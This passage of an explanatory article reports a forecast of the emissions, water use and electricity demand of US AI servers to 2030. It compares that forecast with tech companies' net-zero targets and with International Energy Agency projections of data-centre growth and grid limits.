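The researchers estimated the effects of installing AI servers across the United States under several scenarios. The results depend on how many servers are installed, how efficiently the servers run and where their power comes from. For example, a data centre that uses one terawatt-hour of electricity a year would cause 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 100,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 100 grams.

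Xiao and colleagues found that each year the servers could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and use 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres of water. They could also use a tenth of American electricity by 2030, according to KTH, the Stockholm university where Francesco Fuso Nerini works. Fuso Nerini said that demand rose significantly in every scenario and that "the decisive factor is how the energy is produced".

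Building in states such as Texas, Nebraska, Montana and South Dakota would help because they have plentiful renewable energy and less pressure on water. Emissions could fall by 73%, according to a headline from the business magazine Inc. in the press list of You's laboratory, PEESE. Even in the best case, offsetting the remaining emissions would take the equivalent of 28 gigawatts of wind power or 43 gigawatts of solar.

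"Far off track" fairly describes the physical emissions, but the researchers thought net zero by 2030 unlikely without extensive use of offsets, and companies' targets generally allow some offsetting. A company could therefore use offsets to meet its target while its servers still ran partly on fossil fuels. The forecast covers only AI servers in one country, whereas the targets cover whole companies and vary between them. AFP's *Tech giants' net zero goals verging on fantasy* (2025) lists 2030 for Apple, Google and Meta and 2040 for Amazon, while Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has called its 2030 goal a "moonshot".

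The strongest reply to the forecast is that data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* puts that share at about 1.5% in 2024, and Carbon Brief expects data centres to account for only about a tenth of the growth in demand by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has played down fears that AI alone will derail climate goals, because AI could also make energy systems more efficient. Critics answer that new data centres could revive fossil-fuel power, as Environmental Health News' *AI’s rising energy needs could overwhelm climate efforts without better oversight* reports. The IEA's point does not contradict the forecast, because the promises were made by Google and Microsoft, and a small share of the world's emissions can be a large share of those companies'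 emissions.

The IEA's newer figures support the forecast of fast growth. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports the agency's November projection that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (Enlit World, 2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

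The IEA also expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold back construction, which makes the highest scenarios for 2030 less likely. Texas is one of the states the researchers recommend building in, but the IEA names it among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support.
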